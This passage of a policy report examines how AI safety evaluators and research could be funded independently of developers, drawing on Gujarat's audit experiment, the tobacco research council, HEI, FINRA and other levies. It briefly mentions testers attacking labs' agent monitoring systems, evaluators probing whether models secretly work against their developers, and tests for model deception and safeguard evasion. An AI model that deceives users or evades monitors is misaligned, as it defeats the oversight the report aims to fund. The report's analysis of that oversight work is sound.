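The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those plants' past violations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

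### How much did the pool contribute?

The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show what the central pool achieved alone. They had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone, and wrote that if auditors were paid a fixed fee from a pool but not randomly assigned, plants would still have a reason to shop for a lenient one. Auditors would continue to depend on the plants for their next job, even though the pool paid them.

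There is also some evidence for two other parts of the package, the accuracy bonus and the surprise back-checks. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules, after allowing for earlier trends. When engineers made a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules, the firm that audited it became more accurate at similar plants. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking mattered as well as payment.

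The pool also had enough money to cover the laboratory work. If it had paid only the old price of 24,000 rupees, which was too little for that work, auditors could have been independent of the plants and still invented their readings.

Another reason to be cautious about treating Gujarat as a test of a levy is that the researchers raised the pool's money themselves, and the plants did not pay into it. A levy would give developers a stake in the fund's budget and a reason to lobby over how its managers spent it.

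In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules across the state. 3ie, a non-profit that helped pay for the study, reports that the reform combined random assignment of auditors with accuracy checks. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits could fade over time if the people checking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

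The back-checks worked because a second engineer can measure the pollutant level in a river sample. Some AI evaluations can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, another can rerun the tasks on the same version of the model. But regulators also want to know how a model will behave after release, which no one can measure beforehand. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as systems become more complex.

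Research is even harder to check this way. A fund can pay someone to repeat an experiment, but it has no independent measure of whether a researcher chose an important question or abandoned a promising line of work too soon. An accuracy bonus might even do harm by rewarding researchers for picking questions with predictable answers. A research fund would have to rely more on publication, replication and disagreement between teams.

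### The pool that tobacco companies controlled

The American tobacco industry showed that pooling does little to make research independent when the companies paying for it also run the pool. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer, the main cigarette companies placed an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. They created a joint body to do this, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

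The tobacco companies' research council was structured much like a modern research fund. Several companies contributed, a board of outside scientists reviewed applications, and the grants went to researchers at universities and hospitals, many of whom did competent work. But much of the money went to basic research on the biology of disease, which could continue for years without settling whether cigarettes killed people. Meanwhile, the companies could cite the research as proof that the question was still open.

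The companies' lawyers also chose some "special projects" that could bypass the scientific board, partly to find research and expert witnesses that would help in court. The companies agreed to close the council as part of their 1998 settlement with American states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and that the council had been part of the scheme.

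The council left individual scientists fairly free but still served the cigarette companies that funded it, because the companies controlled the agenda. A safety fund run by AI developers could serve them in the same way even if all its research were honest. It might finance excellent papers on making chatbots more polite and none on whether companies should stop training larger models. A compulsory levy makes this less likely if the people running the fund are independent of the developers, so the choice of board is crucial. The cigarette companies had far more to hide than most industries, though, and the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution partly with carmakers' money, began with a different division of control.

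### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025 to break the commercial tie between developers and evaluators. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. They apply the rate to total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so the contributions would be smaller if some of that spending were unrelated to general-purpose AI.

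The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the evaluator. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, such as experience in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and would approve a list of evaluation methods. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An evaluator who worked with a single company would have to stop working with it after a set period, as auditors of listed companies do in Britain.

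Of the five channels, the proposal deals well with choosing the evaluator and renewing the contract. It does less to limit developers' influence over the question, because they would help shape the approved methods. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have enough access to data, and suggest secure test environments to protect companies' secrets. But a voluntary fund can't force a developer to open its systems.

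The experience in Gujarat raises doubts about relying on rotation. The old rules there already required audit firms to change clients after three years, but auditors still submitted false reports because they needed to attract their next client. Evaluators would get their next job from the proposed fund, so rotation should work better. The fund would work better still if it copied Gujarat's back-checks and paid a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of tests.

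The AI industry's small size is another problem. Gujarat's regulator could spread hundreds of plants among dozens of audit firms, but if five AI developers share four qualified evaluators, every evaluator will be assigned to every developer again within a few years. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, but an evaluator would still have reason to stay on good terms with all five developers, since any of them might later offer it early access to a model or offer its staff jobs.

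Starting the fund through the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would be quicker than passing a law. But the companies paying into the fund would then have a large say in its rules at the start, when the choice of managers and approved methods matters most.

### Who pays AI evaluators now?

Evaluators have had to write their own funding rules, and METR's are among the strictest. METR says it runs on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and its supporters include the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

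METR used to be less strict about donations from AI company employees. In an earlier, undated post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and cited its free access to the companies' models as another example.

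That conflict remains because companies still give METR large numbers of free tokens and access to their systems. The tokens are a payment in kind, which a pool could replace by buying tokens at the normal price. But a pool couldn't buy access to a model that the developer hasn't put on sale.

METR has published some unwelcome findings under this arrangement. It lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both. These results are encouraging, but both companies had agreed to the tests, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a developer preferred not to know about its vulnerabilities.

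An auditor that refuses a company's money may also lack full control over what it publishes. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but they decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in it. A company could therefore make METR's conclusion less convincing by withholding some of the evidence for it.

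METR would turn down donations from employees at leading AI companies, but the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to press for independent audits of frontier models. It had raised $7.5 million, including these donations, when The Decoder published *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage presented the employee donors as insiders who wanted more accountability. He may well be right, but many employees also own shares in their companies, and an outsider can't tell what a particular donor wants.

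Another of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that employs Trout. Insurers have their own interest in audits, which would help them decide what to charge, so funding that is independent of developers can still come from companies with a commercial stake. An insurer's money probably encourages more auditing, whereas a developer's would more likely encourage gentler auditing.

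### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The question of how to pay evaluators became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported.

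CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines were still undecided. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators needed a viable business model. Donations can support a few well-known groups, and METR alone had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But donors can lose interest, and they have no duty to fund an evaluator for every developer. The leaked Anthropic bill might have had developers pay evaluators' salaries. That would give evaluators a steady income, but it would also restore their financial tie to developers unless someone else chose the evaluators and set their pay.

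In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could reduce what evaluators learn from conversations with staff, and a levy would not have prevented it.

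On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives the evaluators some of its internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what an evaluator can negotiate. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request deletions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the deletions affect its conclusions. It can't publish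 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo for this work, or how much. If each of the six people costs $500,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the four-month project would cost about $1 million, a small fraction of what Koivula and Tlaie would ask a single large developer to contribute each year. A pool could easily afford it, and could guarantee Apollo's income whatever Apollo found. But OpenAI would still decide which records Apollo saw, what its employees could safely say and whether to invite the team back, unless the law that created the levy also required developers to give evaluators access and let them publish.

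## How have industry-funded research bodies in other sectors fared?

Companies outside AI have paid for research by independent scientists for decades, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law required it. Five cases, from air pollution, energy, gambling, an oil spill and finance, give some idea of what happens after the funding begins. The energy case covers two institutes because American electricity and gas companies dealt with the same problem differently.

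| Body | Who paid | Compulsion | Who chose the projects | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute (US) | Vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency | None | A committee of scientists, with the board's approval | The agency's support for the main research programme fell by about half in a year |
| Electric Power Research Institute (US) | Electricity companies, and through them their customers | The threat of a federal tax | The industry | Voluntary payments have supported it for more than 50 years |
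| Gas Research Institute (US) | Gas pipelines, and through them their customers | A surcharge under federal regulation | The institute, with the regulator's approval | The compulsory surcharge ended in 2004 |
| Statutory gambling levy (Britain) | Licensed gambling companies | A law, since April 2025 | Public research and health bodies | It raised almost £120 million in its first year |
| Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (US) | BP | A public pledge | A board that BP and an alliance of Gulf states appointed equally | It spent $500 million over about ten years |
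| Office of Financial Research (US) | Large financial companies | A federal law | The office, under the Treasury | The Treasury cut its staff by more than 60% |

### Carmakers and their regulator

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston that funds research on air pollution. Each side had reasons to distrust the other's science. Federal law barred carmakers from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed evidence that the regulator would accept. But no law required them to fund HEI. They provided half of its core funds and the EPA provided the other half, as Heierbacher (2010) explains in *Health Effects Institute (United States)*.

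The sponsors help decide which subjects HEI studies but don't pick the researchers. HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes the process. HEI consults its sponsors and others on a five-year plan, then invites proposals. Independent scientists assess them, HEI's research committee selects the winners, and the board checks the selection process before giving final approval. When a study ends, a review committee separate from the research committee publishes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses alongside the report.

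In *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early review by Congress's audit agency (GAO), officials from both the EPA and the industry described HEI's work as credible and objective. The EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it contributed. However, HEI had completed only four of its projects by then, and the officials came from the organisations that funded HEI.

HEI faced a harder test in the late 1990s. In 1993 Harvard researchers had published a study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data, also linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on this research when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress doubted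 the findings and wanted to see the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised its participants confidentiality.

HEI appointed a separate team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the original researchers gave it their data. Krewski's team checked the records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods to see whether the link disappeared. In 2000 it reported that the original findings held up, although the link was stronger among people with less education. According to HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the reanalysis also kept the participants' details private.

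This result was more convincing because vehicle makers had helped pay for it and would probably have preferred a different answer. An AI safety fund could use the same method when a developer's evidence is too sensitive to publish. A team chosen by the fund could examine the confidential records, try to overturn the developer's conclusions and publish its findings.

HEI still publishes findings that could be inconvenient for its sponsors. Its 2025 report describes one study that found national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, and another that found oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study sites. The American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil both support HEI, and each had an employee among the 21 peer reviewers for its energy programme that year. Two of 21 is a small share, but an AI fund with far fewer experts to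 call on might find it harder to keep developers' staff in a minority.

*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) suggests that a body like this gets its stability from being accountable to opposing authorities, because neither can take it over without destroying its value to the other. This is a hypothesis that the report doesn't formally test. The report also discusses the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology and had a reputation for political neutrality. The office had satisfied both parties, but it had only one source of money, and Congress closed it in 1995, mainly to show that it could cut spending.

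HEI gets most of its funding from the EPA and industry. The EPA's grants for HEI's main research programme fell from $4.30 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.22 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA remained the largest funder overall because it more than doubled its payments for separate energy research, to $5.14 million. Even so, HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, enough to cover deficits of that size for little more than two years.

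In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov. That averages $3 million a year, which is more than HEI received in 2024–25 but well below what it received the year before. In January 2026 Congress cut the EPA's budget by 3.5%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). The EPA had already committed the full $15 million by then, so the cut shouldn't reduce HEI's grant directly. If the agency's support shrinks again when the grant ends, HEI will depend more on the industry whose products it studies, even if no company seeks more influence.

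### Electricity companies and the tax they avoided

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) exists because American electricity companies wanted to prevent a levy. In 1971 members of Congress proposed a federal agency to develop better ways to supply and use electricity, funded by a tax on electricity bills. The companies offered to run a non-profit institute instead, funded by their own dues and by charges that they passed on to customers. Congress accepted, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. EPRI's own magazine, EPRI Journal (1978), described the launch as "spurred by the threat of congressional action" in an article on the institute's first five years.

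The threat raised a lot of money. EPRI (1981) put its 1982 budget at $270 million, or very roughly $900 million in today's prices. The institute worked on nuclear power, coal combustion, transmission, energy use and the environment, among other subjects. Its 650 sponsors owned about 70% of the country's generating capacity.

The owners of the other 30% could benefit from much of the research without paying for it. If they had contributed at the same rate per unit of capacity, EPRI would have had about $115 million more. But 70% is high participation for a voluntary scheme, partly because most of the companies were regulated monopolies at the time. They didn't compete for customers, so they had little reason to keep research from one another. Regulators also generally let them recover their dues through electricity prices, so joining cost their shareholders very little.

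EPRI later moved towards letting members pay for the programmes they wanted, which made it harder to benefit from a programme without paying for it. It now works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries, and its members earn about 90% of American electricity companies' revenue, according to EnergyTech's profile, *Electric Power Research Institute*. The companies' offer therefore did more than delay the tax, since it led to a lasting institution, but it also left them in charge of the research. A federal agency might have spent more on subjects the companies disliked, such as ways for customers to buy less electricity, though nobody can know.

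AI developers could make a similar offer if a safety levy looked likely, perhaps by enlarging the Frontier Model Forum's existing fund. A government might get research funded sooner by accepting. But AI developers compete much more fiercely than electricity companies did in the 1970s, and no regulator guarantees that they can recover their costs, so they would have more reason to let their rivals pay.

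### Gas pipelines and the charge that competition undermined

The gas industry's Gas Research Institute (GRI) had more compulsory funding. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates pipelines between states, approved GRI's research programme and let pipelines add a surcharge to their prices. In the early 1990s the surcharge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas and supported a $200 million programme, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market*. A household that burned 70,000 cubic feet a year would have paid about a dollar.

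The surcharge worked well while customers had no alternative. Regulators then opened the gas market to competition, and a large factory could threaten to switch to another pipeline or burn oil. Suppose a pipeline charged 30 cents to deliver a thousand cubic feet, plus 1.5 cents for GRI, and a factory could get the same service elsewhere for 30 cents in total. To keep the factory's business, the pipeline would have to cut its delivery charge to 28.5 cents, so it would be paying for the research instead of the factory. Several pipelines made this complaint in 1991, when they asked FERC to let them leave the programme.

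The groups that paid also disagreed about the research. Some pipelines resented GRI's growing interest in gas production, and by 1992 gas producers held a third of the seats on its board, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (1992) reported. Steelmakers and other large industrial gas users went to court over charges for "end-use" research, which covered equipment that burns gas. A federal appeals court made FERC reconsider the matter in 1989, but the dispute returned to court, as Judge Wald describes in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. FERC*.

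The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) proposed a surcharge on all gas that passed through the pipelines, with no discounts or exemptions, so that companies couldn't avoid it. The money would pay for the Gas Research Institute's "core" research, which benefited gas consumers in general, and companies could choose whether to fund the rest. This was a sensible response to competition between pipelines, because a pipeline can pass on a cost more easily when its rivals have to pay it too.

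The following year, however, FERC approved a settlement that phased out the compulsory charge and made all funding voluntary after 31 December 2004, according to a later FERC order. GRI became part of the Gas Technology Institute, which asked for another five years as the deadline approached. The American Gas Association and the US Department of Transportation supported the request, as Lorenzetti (2004) reported in *GTI debates*. The charge still ended, and the institute had to rely on voluntary funding from customers and sponsors.

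GRI had a regulator's approval and a reliable charge, but both depended on how the industry was organised. An AI levy would apply to competing companies from the start, so it should cover every developer, foreign or domestic, that sells to the same customers, and charge them all on the same basis. Otherwise the companies that pay will have a good argument for ending it. They will also want a say in the research, and may want different things from it.

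### Britain's gambling companies

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, once required companies to contribute to research, education and treatment for gambling problems as a condition of their licences, but let them decide how much to give. Some gave only token sums. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity, and critics doubted that anyone could study gambling independently while the companies could reduce their donations whenever they liked.

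On 6 April 2025 the government replaced these contributions with a statutory levy. Ministers wanted "sufficient and sustainable" funding that would fill gaps in evidence and treatment, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The earlier arrangement illustrates why a duty to contribute needs a minimum amount.

The levy applies to a company's gross gambling yield, which is what it keeps from bets after paying winnings but before operating costs. Rates range from 1.1% for online gambling companies to 0.1% for pool betting, according to SBC News (2025), so an online company with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million. The government took account of operating costs and the harm associated with each kind of gambling when it set the rates, according to *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024), a summary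 by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

Every company with the same type of licence pays the same rate, however careful it is. A legislature could similarly charge AI developers more for broad kinds of activity that it considers riskier.

The law splits the proceeds by purpose:

- 50% pays for treatment, through NHS England and public bodies in Scotland and Wales
- 30% pays for prevention, including public health campaigns
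- 20% goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees Britain's research councils, for a research programme.

Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reported these shares when the government announced the plan. Gambling companies have no say in how the money is spent, according to a UK government press release. The Gambling Commission collects and distributes the levy under the government's strategic direction, so the research is more independent of the industry than of ministers.

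Companies made their first payments by October 2025. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million that year, more than the £100 million the government had expected. A 20% share for research would be about £24 million.

The levy has had early success in raising money, but it is too early to credit it with better research. In December 2025 ministers still expected the research programme's co-ordination centre to launch in April 2026, a year after the levy began. It is less clear how much UKRI has awarded since then, and to whom. Projects that began in 2026 will mostly need several years to produce results.

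The UK government also had to keep existing services running during the change. In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance*, it promised to protect the experience and services that the voluntary system had built up. An AI levy could also leave a funding gap if developers stopped their voluntary grants as soon as the law passed, while the new fund was still hiring staff and writing its rules.

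### BP's money after the Gulf oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted almost three months. In May, under intense public pressure, BP pledged up to $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects. No law required this, although BP faced lawsuits and a criminal investigation.

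BP shared control of the money with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five US states on the Gulf. BP and the alliance each appointed half of a 20-member research board, and Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, chaired it. The board ran what became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). Under its rules, outside experts assessed proposals on their merits, and researchers could publish without BP's approval.

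BP gave three research institutions in the Gulf region $25 million for urgent studies before the board's main programme began. Oil disperses and breaks down, so scientists who waited a year for a grant would have lost evidence. The board then offered at least $37.5 million a year to between four and eight groups of researchers, according to GoMRI's *Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative Names Chief Scientific Officer*. Ten years of guaranteed funding let them hire and train people for long projects. AI safety researchers may also need quick grants after a serious incident, while developers still have the relevant records and the same version of the model.

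According to its own accounts, GoMRI spent $413.1 million on research (about 83% of the total), $50.8 million on administration (about 10%), $20.6 million on archiving data and $15.5 million on outreach. The work involved 1,106 scientists, 367 postdoctoral researchers and 638 doctoral students, along with many other students and staff.

These numbers are impressive, but they measure activity, not how much the research will improve the next oil spill response or whether another group could have learned as much for $300 million. Independent evaluations of the programme's overall results seem to be scarce. Its rules on publication and peer review are good reasons to trust individual papers, but they are weaker evidence that the board chose the best questions.

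The same spill led to another research programme. As part of their criminal settlements, BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, agreed to pay $500 million to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy put the money in an endowment to spend within 30 years, according to the National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014). The programme covers offshore drilling safety, health and the environment, and the companies have no role in running it. BP's voluntary initiative could start sooner because it did not have to wait for a settlement, but the academy's endowment can support research for much longer.

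Both programmes also depended on a disaster. BP would have been very unlikely to offer $500 million for research on oil spills in 2009, when its rivals were offering nothing. Waiting for AI developers to make a similar pledge would mean getting the money after the harm that the research was supposed to prevent.

### A research office that companies pay for and politicians control

The Office of Financial Research is the closest of the five cases to a levy that pays for a public research institute. Congress created it within the Treasury in 2010, after the financial crisis, to spot dangers that individual bank regulators might miss. It collects and standardises financial data, studies risks to the system and publishes tools such as an index of financial stress. In 2024 it adopted a rule to collect data on a large, poorly understood market in short-term loans between financial companies.

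The Office of Financial Research gets its money from compulsory assessments on large bank holding companies and any other financial companies that regulators judge important enough to the financial system, according to the Brookings Institution's *What is the Office of Financial Research*. Unlike the rest of the Treasury, it isn't funded through annual appropriations from Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as unusual for a body that is neither an independent agency nor a regulator.

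Despite this protection, the office has twice faced deep cuts under President Trump. In 2018 it laid off 40 people as part of a plan to cut its budget by a quarter, to about $76 million, according to Competition Policy International. It later grew again, to a budget of $110.7 million and 196 staff in fiscal year 2025, but the Treasury Department planned to cut these to $85.5 million and 72 staff for 2026.

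The office lost about half its staff during 2025, and the Treasury then planned to cut the remaining staff to 70 by mid-May 2026, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026). The Treasury said in its budget papers that it wanted to make the office more efficient and limit its purchases to what the law required. The magazine Government Executive (2026) pointed out that the cuts did not reduce the federal deficit, because financial companies funded the office.

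A shortage of money can't explain cuts on this scale. Under the Treasury's plan, the office would have $125.9 million available in 2026, spend $85.5 million, and lose another $4.3 million to automatic federal spending cuts, which apply even though companies fund the office. It would end the year with $36.1 million. The levy had protected the office's income, but the Treasury still controlled how many staff it could have.

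Republicans in Congress have also tried to remove the levy. Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Critics argue that the office duplicates other agencies' work and that its fees lack proper oversight. In 2025 the House passed a version of a large budget bill that would have ended the office's funding. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that the bill could not include the measure, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. In January 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to guarantee the office a minimum budget and staff size.

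Foster's proposal addresses the weakness more directly than a larger levy would. An AI safety law could likewise require the government to spend a minimum share of the proceeds each year, or to pay the money to a body outside any ministry. A later legislature could repeal either rule, but it would have to do so openly, which is harder than having a minister approve a smaller staff budget. The critics' concern about oversight is also reasonable, because an office that never has to ask the legislature for money needs another way to show that it spends its funds well, such as regular outside reviews.

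### What the more trusted bodies had in common

HEI has the best evidence of trust across opposing sides, since both the regulator and the companies accepted its work. BP's initiative adopted several similar safeguards, but there is less evidence of what outsiders thought of its results. In both, the companies shared control with public bodies that had different interests. Scientists assessed proposals on their merits, and no sponsor could block publication. Both also planned their research over several years, so a team was less likely to lose its funding over a single unwelcome paper.

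HEI also does not advocate policies, according to a Health Effects Institute presentation, and an AI safety fund might find this rule harder to adopt. The rule helps HEI keep the support of sponsors who disagree about regulation. An AI fund could publish evidence that a model deceives its users but make no recommendation about banning it, leaving individual researchers free to argue for a ban. The fund would probably lose some influence this way, but it would be acceptable to both sides.

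Peer review and grants to respected universities are not enough by themselves to make an industry-funded research body independent. The tobacco companies' research council had both, but no public body with opposing interests shared control of it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has produced useful research for decades while the electricity industry has set its agenda. Whether that counts as success depends on whether a government wants research that helps companies or research that might restrain them.

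These five cases can't prove a general rule, because they are well-known examples with good records, and funds that failed quietly are much harder to find. Other cases, such as Brazil's requirement that oil companies spend part of their revenue on research, might suggest different lessons. None of the five had a comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment, so we can't tell whether HEI's rules made its sponsors behave well or sponsors who already wanted credible research agreed to good rules. Air pollution was also an established field, with instruments and death records that both sides could check. AI safety researchers agree less about what to measure, so the same rules might not earn them the same trust.

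## Who would control an industry-funded AI safety institute?

Carmakers and their regulator share the cost and control of the Health Effects Institute. The main American proposals for an industry-funded AI safety institute follow a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry pays for all of FINRA's work and fills almost half the seats on its board, while a federal agency supervises it.

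### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join, follow FINRA's rules and accept its inspections. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation.

FINRA's members pay an annual charge on their revenue, a charge for each registered broker and a fee on trades, among other fees. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Congress does not vote on FINRA's budget each year.

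FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Small, medium and large firms each elect some of the industry governors, so the biggest brokers can't take every industry seat. The SEC can reject or rewrite FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

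Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the government ready to step in if needed. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Frazier expects an AI body that can block a model's release to come under greater federal control too, because any decision that costs a developer billions of dollars will bring demands for federal supervision.

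FINRA has a public majority on its board and a federal supervisor, but critics still accuse it of being lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that thought at least 13 deserved the label, isn't neutral, because it advises law firms in securities disputes. None of this proves capture, but a legislature that copied FINRA's board could not assume that the board alone would make an AI institute strict.

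### Hassabis's framework

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls it a Standards Body and wants the United States to set it up under federal oversight. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them, which it updates as AI improves. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Less capable models are exempt.
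2. Developers voluntarily give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests each model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where the tests bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

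Hassabis's own text limits the review period to a maximum of 30 days, although Kahn describes it as at least 30 days. A review that short could miss faults that appear only when an AI agent works for days at a time.

At first the body would consult developers when writing its tests. Later it would write them alone and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could even coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

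Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests worked well enough, or by when. Developers that wanted to stay in the voluntary stage could keep finding faults in them. Yoshua Bengio, who proposed spending one-third of research budgets on safety, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

Hassabis writes that funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry". It would pay for first-rate technical staff and the computing power for large-scale tests. He doesn't specify a sum, a formula for dividing the cost or a penalty for refusing to pay.

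Elsewhere in his framework, Hassabis lists "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research" among the good practices that frontier developers would be encouraged to adopt, along with strong cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. His plan amounts to a pooled fund for testing plus a voluntary version of the in-house mandate. He wants the body to encourage independent auditors, so outside researchers might get some work designing benchmarks, but he proposes no research grants for them.

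His text is also brief about control, specifying only that the board should include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he more specifically described a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

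### From the White House to the Standards Authority

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal (2026). It was unclear who would fund the regulator.

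The companies had commercial reasons to welcome a permanent body. In June, sudden export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its best models, and OpenAI had changed a launch at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A body with published tests and a 30-day limit would have made such interventions easier to predict.

The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had told the three companies to find an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

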